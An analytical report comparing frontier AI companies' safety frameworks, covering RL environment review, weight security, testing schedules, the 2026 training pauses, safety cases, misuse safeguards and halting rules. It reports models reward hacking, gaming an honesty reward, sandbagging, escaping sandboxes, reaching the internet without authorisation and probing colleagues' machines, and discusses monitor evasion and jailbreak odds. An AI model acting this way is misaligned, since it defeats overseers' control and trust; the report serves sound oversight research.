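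The 2026 incidents drew attention to a different kind of training data: the simulated environments used in reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks in these environments and receives rewards for success. The model can learn to exploit flaws in an environment to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Anthropic tested how much this matters by training a model on 80 real RL environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they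 are the only cause of misalignment.

By the time of that experiment, Anthropic already had a fairly strict rule. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month because flaws were appearing faster than staff could review them. It flagged more than 10% of these environments and required each repaired one to pass a new review before being used in another training run. Anthropic presented this as an engineering practice and did not tie it to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could drop the rule without amending the policy.

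A framework could turn the practice into a numerical commitment. For example, if reviewers checked a random sample of 300 environments and found no serious flaw, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all environments had one. This assumes that reviewers recognise serious flaws, but Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### Weight security

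Nearly every framework covers weight security, but companies usually tie the stronger requirements to a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, requires safeguards during development for "systems that reach Critical capability." A model that crosses the threshold during training could therefore spend weeks under the weaker protection, unless the company tests often or acts on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

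The frameworks also differ in what they require of security staff. An outcome requirement specifies a result, such as keeping the weights safe from an organised criminal group, while a measure requirement specifies an action, such as encrypting the weights or having two people approve every access.

Google DeepMind states its recommended security levels as outcomes, using a shared scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND defined five levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Readers can look up what a level means and compare it with another company's. However, Google may accept weaker security if its competitors do.

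G42 writes its own outcome statements, the strictest of which is that security should resist even state-backed attempts at theft. Amazon mostly lists measures, over nearly three pages. xAI's August 2025 framework had a single sentence, in which the company stated that its security standards were sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. The sentence gives an outcome and names the attacker, but it doesn't cover theft by states or list measures that a reader could check.

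Requirements that specify outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, and they leave engineers free to replace an old defence with a better one. But outcomes are hard to verify, because a successful thief may leave no trace. Specific measures are easier to check, and an auditor can confirm in a day that a company encrypts its weights. However, a company can carry out every measure on its list and still be open to an attack that nobody thought of. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A list of named measures would not have anticipated all of these issues.

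The best requirements would state an outcome and show how the measures achieve it. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, for a total of two terabytes. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the cluster to one megabyte a second, copying the model takes about 23 days. A security team that reliably notices a leak within a week would stop the thief before a third of the file had been copied. The amount a thief could take depends on both the traffic limit and the detection time, and an auditor could test both by asking an outside team to try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size.

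### Testing schedules

Tests during a training run are useful because the company can still undo recent training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in RL training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to game a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments. It had not detected reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

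All three frameworks in METR's first comparison, in 2024, included tests during training as well as before and after release. But few companies specify when those tests must happen. Naver promises to test every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

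Under a fourfold trigger, a company may do most of its training after the last required test. Suppose it trains a model on ten times the effective compute of its predecessor, at a steady rate over 100 days. The new model matches the old one's compute on day 10 and reaches four times that amount on day 40, which triggers a test. The next trigger, at sixteen times, would not come until day 160, so the company would not have to test again in the final 60 days. With a doubling rule, it would test on days 20, 40 and 80.

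Whether compute or elapsed time matters more depends on how fast the technology is advancing. The table shows how long it would take to reach each trigger at the two yearly rates in Anthropic's example, in which effective compute grows ninefold at the normal rate and 81-fold at the doubled rate.

| Rise in effective compute | At ninefold a year | At 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
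| Fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A six-month limit comes before the fourfold trigger at the slower rate but after it at the faster rate, when a company that relied on the time limit alone would test too late. Anthropic was right to use both. The time limit also covers improvements that add little compute, such as better tools.

At either rate, Naver's three-month limit would come before its other trigger, a sixfold improvement. This is fortunate because the sixfold trigger is hard to interpret. A model that already scores above 17% on a test would have to score over 100% to improve sixfold.

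Anthropic's current policy, Version 3.4, still sets a deadline of three to six months, but the deadline now applies to risk reports. Because a report's cut-off date can fall 30 days before publication, a model that appeared just after one cut-off could wait about seven months for the next report. The reports give a fuller account of the risks than a set of test scores would, but their deadline has little to do with how far a particular training run has progressed.

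More frequent tests could still miss a dangerous ability. Stelling and colleagues note that a model might conceal one during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A company that expected this could also monitor the model's behaviour throughout training, as Anthropic was doing in February.

### The training pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026, which gives an unusual chance to see whether written conditions did any work.

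OpenAI's August slowdown involved several decisions. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 7 August, it paused the Astra work that did not meet its new controls.

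Only the last of these follows clearly from a published rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". But OpenAI acted before concluding that Astra was at the Critical level.

OpenAI gave reasons for the broader slowdown but cited no clause of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not want people to see its new safety measures simply as a reaction to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled a promise to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Nobody outside the company could have predicted a pause from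 that promise. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

The large run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI introduced new security and safety requirements. Some of these were more exact than anything in the framework. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

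OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October. Twenty-three days after the restart, the research model reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how, before the restart, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to communicate across barriers, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

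This is a better basis for resuming than a list of completed upgrades, because OpenAI attacked its own defences and published some of what failed. But "trivially" does not rule out a difficult route, and OpenAI judged the result itself. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

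Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. On 14 August, the company said that following the safeguards in its 186-page risk report would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The statements are compatible because a company can pause work that its policy allows. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the training resumed once the company had installed a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment. Some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better classifier.

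On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, at least six weeks later. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay did not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

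| Pause | Published condition that triggered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: Astra work without the new security controls | Safeguards during development at the Critical level, applied early | Each job resumed as it met the controls |
| OpenAI, August: two weeks of RL training, and the largest run until 28 August | None cited | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements |
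| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October: most capable models | None cited | Attempts to break out, followed by repairs |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk RL environments | None cited | A new classifier, with some environments still paused |
| Anthropic, November to January: next model's pretraining | None cited; a new internal standard | Planned for January, once security and alignment improve |

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the closest to an ideal pre-training condition, because the company set a standard and waited when it fell short. Publishing the standard would be more useful to outsiders, who currently cannot tell whether a January start would mean that Anthropic had met it or had decided to stop waiting. The company has shown that it can set such conditions. When it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year, each team had to meet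 strict exit criteria before returning to its old job.

The pauses show that companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. Several followed something a model had done, whereas most capability thresholds are about what a model can do. A framework could fill this gap by adding an event trigger. For example, if a model in training gained unauthorised internet access, the company might have to halt all runs on models of similar ability until it had found and fixed the cause and passed a new escape test, which an outside team could run.

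### Safety cases for training runs

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as support for a decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

OpenAI adopted this broader view after the September incident. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

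The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would:

- clean up training data with both AI agents and manual review, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment;
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block the run;
- hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning;
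- use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch;
- store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

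An automatic pause is a real condition for continuing, because training stops unless someone acts. OpenAI has since built a system called "Control Room" that can halt further model output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reported in November.

The vetoes are weaker than they look because every named reviewer works for OpenAI and the guidelines do not set a level of risk at which a reviewer must refuse. The guidelines also cover only RL, so they would not apply to the pretraining run that Anthropic delayed, or to internal use. Still, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

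A safety case for a training run is harder to write than one for a finished model because the model keeps changing. The argument that it lacks a dangerous ability gets weaker as training continues, and the argument that it is unlikely to attempt harm depends on tendencies that further training may change. The safety case therefore has to rely mainly on the argument that the controls would work. According to OpenAI's account from 18 November, the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research for this reason, and trains frontier models without live internet access.

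OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model can advance to each new stage. For outsiders to be able to check this condition, OpenAI would need to say when a safety case expires. For example, a safety case approved at the start of a training run might expire once effective compute doubled or a checkpoint performed better than forecast. Training would then stop unless the reviewers approved a new one.

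## Conditions on release and internal use

Once a model is trained, its danger depends on who can use it and what it can access. A framework has to distinguish at least four settings, because the company keeps a different amount of control in each.

| Setting | Who can use the model | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the AI agents they run, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Watch every session, restrict permissions, stop the model |
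| Limited access | Customers the company has vetted | Check identities, set different limits for each customer, withdraw access |
| Public access | Anyone with an account | Filter requests, monitor use, ban accounts, withdraw the model |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Almost nothing |

Limiting a model to fewer users usually reduces misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 would seriously try to cause a catastrophe with a model that is good at finding software flaws. A public product with 100 million users would have about 1,000 of them, while a programme for 500 security specialists would probably have none, even before the company checked anyone's identity. The real difference is smaller because attackers would apply to join the programme or steal a member's account, but it is still large enough to justify releasing some abilities only to selected users. In its 2026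 plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI proposes giving advanced capabilities to "trusted defenders", such as government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Internal use carries less risk of misuse by outsiders but more risk from the model itself. Staff often connect a model to source code and internal systems that customers cannot reach, so a model that acts against its developer's intentions could do more damage there than in a public chat window.

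A capability threshold alone cannot determine whether a deployment is acceptable. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) explains that this also depends on the expected effect of the safeguards and on society's resilience. Meta's first policy based its risk ratings partly on whether the model was proposed for closed deployment, limited release or release of its weights. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk if it ran on Meta's own servers and high risk if people could download it.

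OpenAI also varies its requirements by deployment setting. Under Version 2 of its framework, external deployment of a model at the High level for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misuse, while "large-scale internal deployment" requires safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reopens its assessment if the setting changes significantly, for example if it lets customers fine-tune the model. But it doesn't specify how many employees or agents make internal use large-scale.

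### Safeguard thresholds for misuse

OpenAI's framework lists three possible claims about safeguards against malicious users. The "robustness" claim is that users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). The "usage monitoring" claim is that the company catches users before their misuse reaches an unacceptable scale. The "trust-based access" claim is that the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. OpenAI must show that one or more of these claims covers every plausible known route to severe harm.

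This is a good structure, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75%, the highest mark for a qualitative safeguard threshold against misuse. OpenAI also promises to choose a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it published no figures for these thresholds in Version 2. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its safeguard sections generally don't set a level of assurance.

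OpenAI has stopped rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, a measure it now calls flawed. A model might refuse every question in a standard test but answer the same questions after an attacker rephrased them.

In Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set an outcome that its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, had to achieve. Attackers with realistic access and resources had to be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with the other tools available to them. The wording covers the attacker's resources and a baseline, which many thresholds lack, but "consistently" could permit occasional leaks. The standard also applied only to "generally accessible systems", so a programme for vetted users would need its own. In Version 3.4, Anthropic asks for a strong argument instead.

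Meta's first policy required safeguards to reduce risk to "moderate levels", and it scored 10% for this requirement. Version 2 keeps a target of "moderate or lower" risk. Presumably this means the model could not "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is still a loose standard.

| Company and version | What the safeguards must achieve | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Version 2 | Robustness, monitoring or vetted access must cover each known route to severe harm | Critical: not yet specified |
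| Anthropic, v2.2 (replaced) | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously useful information consistently | ASL-4: no threshold |
| Anthropic, v3.4 | A strong argument that the risk is acceptable | No detailed safeguards specified in advance |
| G42, edition compared in December 2025 | Measures described in detail for Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4: no detailed measures |
| Meta, Version 2 | Risk reduced to "moderate or lower" | Critical applies when Meta cannot mitigate the risk |

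No company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds against misuse. The frameworks also tend to give the most detail about the lower risk levels, which matter least. Stelling and colleagues found that G42 described safeguards for its first three levels but not the fourth, and that Anthropic described ASL-2 safeguards in detail but only outlined those for ASL-3.

OpenAI's framework did not fully specify what a model at its highest risk level, Critical, would need. In April 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it in 2026, before the update, so OpenAI had to work out the requirements when it already had a Critical model.

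A company may not know which safeguards will work against abilities that no model has yet shown, so it has some excuse for leaving the highest level blank. But it can still state the result it wants without naming the methods, as G42 did for weight security.

### Why a 99% success rate can be inadequate

Stelling and colleagues suggest measurable thresholds such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% or a refusal rate above 99%. Either would be an improvement but would not be enough by itself.

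If a safeguard stops 99% of independent attempts, the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An attacker who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 500 attempts, the chance is above 99%. To keep the chance of a success in 100 attempts to 1%, the safeguard would have to stop about 99.99% of them.

Monitoring can lower the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of banning the account after each blocked attempt. On any attempt, the attacker then has a 1% chance of success and a 19.8% chance of a ban (20% of the other 99%). If they keep trying until one or the other happens, they have a 4.8% chance of succeeding before they are banned. But an attacker who can open more accounts can start again.

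| Attacker's position | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts, no bans | 63% |
| One account, with bans | 5% |
| Ten accounts, with bans | 39% |
| 20 accounts, with bans | 63% |

An attacker with 20 accounts can offset the bans. The bans are a nuisance if an account takes a minute to open, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a different verified identity. OpenAI's three claims each concern one of these numbers: robustness lowers the 1%, monitoring raises the 20%, and access checks limit the number of accounts. A company could accept a weaker filter if its identity checks were strict, so outsiders can learn little about the overall protection from a single refusal rate.

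Real jailbreak attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the developer. Someone who repeats the same failed trick 100 times may have no better chance than after trying it once. A dangerous project may also require dozens of correct answers, and an attacker who needed many attempts for each one would give monitors many chances to notice. The worst case is a jailbreak that works on almost any question, because an attacker who finds it can then get the other answers easily.

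The speed of repairs then matters more than the refusal rate. If attackers find one such jailbreak a month and the company takes three days to fix each, the model is exposed about 10% of the time. OpenAI's list of possible measures includes the time taken to patch a known jailbreak and "success per resources", meaning the resources an attacker needs to succeed, but it sets no target for either.

A safeguard threshold that used these ideas might read:

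> Before public release, the company must show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 outside teams could get detailed answers to half of a secret set of dangerous questions before losing all their accounts. Each team has $10,000, ten accounts and four skilled people with 200 hours each.

Proving this would take a lot of work. If 20 teams tried and all failed, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of such teams would succeed. To get that figure below 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail, which at 800 hours per team comes to 47,200 hours, or about 26 years of work for one person. A company might reasonably choose a looser limit or smaller teams, but it would have to say so, and readers could judge whether a 14% chance of success for each determined team was tolerable.

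### Safeguards against a misaligned model

Identity checks do little when the threat comes from the model itself. OpenAI's framework lists five possible claims for this case: the model lacks the ability to act on its own, it reliably applies human values, it follows instructions that rule out severe harm, human and AI overseers would catch harmful actions in time, or the system around the model gives it no way to carry out such actions.

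Other companies mostly describe research they intend to do. In the SaferAI study, the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "actively researching" how to deal with models at its highest misalignment level. OpenAI concedes that "many of the techniques require further research", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's proposed directions "quite concerning/inadequate".

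Oddly, only one of OpenAI's three High thresholds, the one for cybersecurity, directly requires safeguards against misalignment. Reaching High for self-improvement triggers only security controls. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any High model, as part of OpenAI's research on long-range autonomy, but this is weaker than requiring the safeguards themselves.

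The companies' main explanation is that there is no accepted way to measure the problem. Weapons and cyberattacks have historical precedents, but risks from autonomous behaviour "lack established assessment frameworks", according to the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because its thresholds for that risk were exploratory.

This is a fair reason for not quantifying a model's values. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can recognise the test, and OpenAI's condition of "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming shows how little precision is currently possible. The same reason is much weaker for leaving out the controls around the model, because engineers can test those without knowing anything about its values.

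OpenAI's appendix suggests two ways to test monitors and security controls. Testers can train an agent to be hostile, or act as one themselves, and measure what share of the harmful actions the monitors catch. They can also build a simpler, weaker version of the security controls and see whether the model can get past it. If it can't, the full version is probably safe from that model. A framework could turn both tests into requirements by setting a minimum catch rate and forbidding tool use if the model gets past the weaker version.

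The catch rate needs to come with a limit on false alarms. Suppose staff run 100,000 agent sessions a day, and ten of them involve a serious breach. A monitor that catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones. Reviewers would soon come to expect false alarms and might dismiss the real ones.

OpenAI already has a numerical rule, though it is outside the framework. The company has 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the activity. It also aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools after 7 August.

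Under this rule, a real breach could continue for an hour. An agent that acted once every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time, which is too many if one of them could be irreversible. The rule still shows that a company can write a measurable requirement for controlling a model without first solving alignment.

### Use inside the company

Companies often use a model internally well before releasing it, sometimes in versions without the usual refusals. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes several dangers. An employee could use such a model for an attack or have it help steal its own weights. The model could also subtly sabotage safety research, for instance by altering a few results or steering researchers towards dead ends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incidents of July 2026 to a new aircraft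 crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

One of those incidents involved an unreleased OpenAI model built to work for long periods on open-ended tasks. Its work had led to a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the persistence that made the model useful also gave it more opportunities to take actions users had not authorised. In one case, according to Transformer, it hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results on GitHub, although OpenAI had instructed it to keep them private.

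OpenAI found these problems during a limited, monitored rollout to its own staff, after its existing tests had missed them. It paused access, studied the failures and added evaluations based on them. It then restored limited access with a new monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm is false. Users can also inspect more of what the model has done.

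Before the restart, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource was missing and began connecting to other running machines without a good reason. It also tried other employees' machines but failed to get in.

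The pause shows the value of a small internal rollout, since OpenAI learned about the failures before customers had the model. The replay is weaker evidence for the restart. OpenAI had studied these failures before it tested the new safeguards on them, so good results are a less reliable guide to how the safeguards would handle new ones. "Considerably more" could mean 60% or 99%. The judgement of low severity also depended partly on luck or other controls, since the attempt to reach colleagues' machines would have been more serious if it had worked. A user who wants a task finished has a reason to dismiss the monitor's warning.

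OpenAI's written rule on internal use probably would not have required any of this, because it applies to large-scale deployment of models at the High level for cybersecurity, and this was a limited rollout. Yet a few sessions with too much access were enough for the model to cause trouble, so a threshold based on permissions would fit the risk better than one based on the number of users. A company could require misalignment safeguards whenever a model can run code on a machine with internet access or use an employee's credentials, even if only one person is using it.

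OpenAI has since moved in that direction, reporting in November that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Staff can give the models in these deployments access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家. OpenAI relies more on a model's alignment during internal deployment than during training. Alignment is the safeguard it is least able to measure, so limits on the models' permissions are especially important.

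A restart rule could also be more exact than the one OpenAI used in July. The company might withhold half of the known failures from the engineers who design the new monitor, then test the monitor on those failures and on new attempts by people playing a hostile model. It could set the required catch rate before seeing the results. For the most serious alarms, someone other than the user could decide whether the session continues.

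### Published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards available in the other settings. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks offer almost no protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can try a dangerous request as often as they like without risking a ban. They can also train the model to stop refusing and share the modified copy, so others don't have to repeat the work.

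The remaining protection is the model's lack of dangerous ability, for example because the developer removed certain material from its training data. The safeguard threshold therefore largely becomes a capability threshold, which the company has to test on a version of the model that skilled people have tried to make dangerous. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should match their methods to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning a model before the company releases its weights.

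The test also has to allow for later improvements, because a company cannot recall weights it has published. Suppose a company will not accept a model that completes more than 10% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its model completes 8% at release, but 15% a year later because people have built better tools for it. The company can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's servers, but if the weights are public, every existing copy stays above the limit. A company that publishes weights needs a much wider safety margin than one that keeps them private, and it has to choose that margin before it knows how good the tools will become.

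A framework could require a period of hosted use before a company releases a model's weights. The company might offer the model through its own service for six months, study how people misuse it, and then repeat the fine-tuning tests with the best tools available at that point. The delay would hinder independent researchers and small firms that need the weights, so it makes little sense for a model far below every capability threshold. For a model close to a threshold, the delay would give the company a chance to discover a mistake while it could still correct it.

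## What a company must do when a threshold is reached

A halting rule should be clear enough for staff to act on as soon as a company finds that a model has crossed the highest capability threshold in its framework. The rule should state which result triggers it, how soon staff must act, what work stops and who decides. It should also state any exceptions, what would allow work to resume, and whom the company has to inform. If the rule omits any of these, the company may be able to continue the work without technically breaking its commitment.

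### Comparing halting rules

The table compares four halting rules. OpenAI's was still in use in September 2026. Anthropic has replaced v2.2, and Google DeepMind has replaced Version 2.0 (February 2025) of its framework, but both old versions show how companies have written these rules.

| | OpenAI, Version 2 | Anthropic, v2.2 | Google DeepMind, Version 2.0 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
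| Trigger | A model reaches Critical and OpenAI has not specified safeguards for that level | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic cannot yet provide | Available safeguards may not be enough for a flagged model | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate |
| Deadline | None | Prompt action, with no number of days | None | None |
| What stops | "Further development" | Release, or training of comparable models, if interim measures are not enough | Deployment or development "may" go on hold | Development and deployment |
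| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Exceptions | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones | Interim measures; a similar clause about rivals | None in the clause | None in the clause |
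| Restart | OpenAI has specified the safeguards | The required safeguards are in place | Adequate safeguards are in place | Safeguards have improved enough to meet the risk |
| Who is told | Staff on request; the public at major releases | The board, and the US government when a model needs stronger safeguards | The company aims to tell authorities about serious unmitigated risks | Nobody named in the clause |

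None of the four frameworks sets a deadline in days. Without one, a company can keep asking for more tests before it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's advisers may request "deep dive" research when they want more evidence, and OpenAI has a fast track for urgent risks, but neither procedure has a time limit.

Companies are much clearer about who decides than about what that person has to do. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and ten scored at least 50% for their decision protocols, but none scored above 50% for a commitment to halt. Few companies have anyone independent to challenge the decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

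OpenAI's Version 2 has a clear chain of command. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action, which it must try to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. But OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without their advice, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

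Giving one person the power to stop a model makes it clear who is responsible and lets the company act quickly in an emergency. The weakness is that the same person can also restart it. It would be safer to let any one of several people stop the model but require all of them to approve a restart. If three people each had an independent 20% chance of missing a serious problem, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. In practice the rate would be higher, because they would read the same reports and work for the same company.

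### How "will", "may" and "as appropriate" change a promise

Halting clauses differ in whether they require a company to stop. Microsoft promised that it "will pause" development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, so carrying on would break that promise. Google DeepMind wrote only that its response "may involve" putting work on hold, which means it could carry on in the same situation and still be consistent with its framework.

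The phrase "as appropriate" falls somewhere in between. A company that promises to pause as appropriate has to consider pausing, but it decides what is appropriate. Outsiders could show a breach only if they knew that the company had not considered a pause, or that it had privately concluded that a pause was appropriate but had not paused.

The same differences appear across OpenAI's documents.

| OpenAI's wording | Source | What OpenAI could do without breaking it |
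|---|---|---|
| "halt further development" | Version 2, for Critical models | Resume once it has specified safeguards |
| "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties" | Version 2, on outside testing | Decide that a release does not need outside testing |
| "may reverse a decision" | Version 2, on the board | Let every decision stand |
| "expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" | Version 2, on models reaching Critical | Reach Critical without an update |
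| "expected to pause the activity" | Monitoring rules, 18 August 2026 | Blame an employee who fails to pause it |
| "can stop workloads as appropriate" | Astra system card, September 2026 | Let a flagged job continue |

Firm wording is not enough if the trigger is vague. Microsoft's "will pause" depends on Microsoft's judgement that it cannot "sufficiently mitigate" a risk, so an optimistic company might never conclude that it had to pause. Softer wording can be reasonable when a monitoring system produces many false alarms, because stopping every flagged job would disrupt a lot of harmless work. The company could still remove most of the discretion by saying who may dismiss an alarm, on what evidence and within what time.

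OpenAI now describes its Safety Advisory Group's role in weaker terms than it did in 2025. Under Version 2, the group is responsible for assessing safeguards for every deployment the framework covers. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The post covers research and internal use as well as release, so OpenAI may mean only that the group doesn't review every minor decision. But a reader can't tell which decisions the group must still review.

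### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for the Critical level. Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework has a separate Critical-level instruction for each of its three risk areas. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time.

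| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What Version 2 required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Additional safeguards for a model that has reached or is forecast to reach Critical |
| 18 August | Kept many Astra jobs paused while others continued under the new controls | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | The same |
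| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | A halt unless OpenAI had specified a Critical standard |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra with restricted cyber features | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a decision by OpenAI's leaders |

The wording of the trigger made a large difference because OpenAI must apply extra safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical, but must halt development only once a model has reached it. For 25 days, OpenAI's position was that Astra might have reached Critical, so it could reasonably argue that it had to protect the model but did not have to stop developing it. By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, it had decided that the safeguards were ready.

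OpenAI used those weeks to run more tests, and nothing in its account suggests that it delayed the conclusion on purpose. But Version 2 would have allowed a less careful company to put off the halt until it was ready to resume, by continuing to say that it "could not rule out" Critical.

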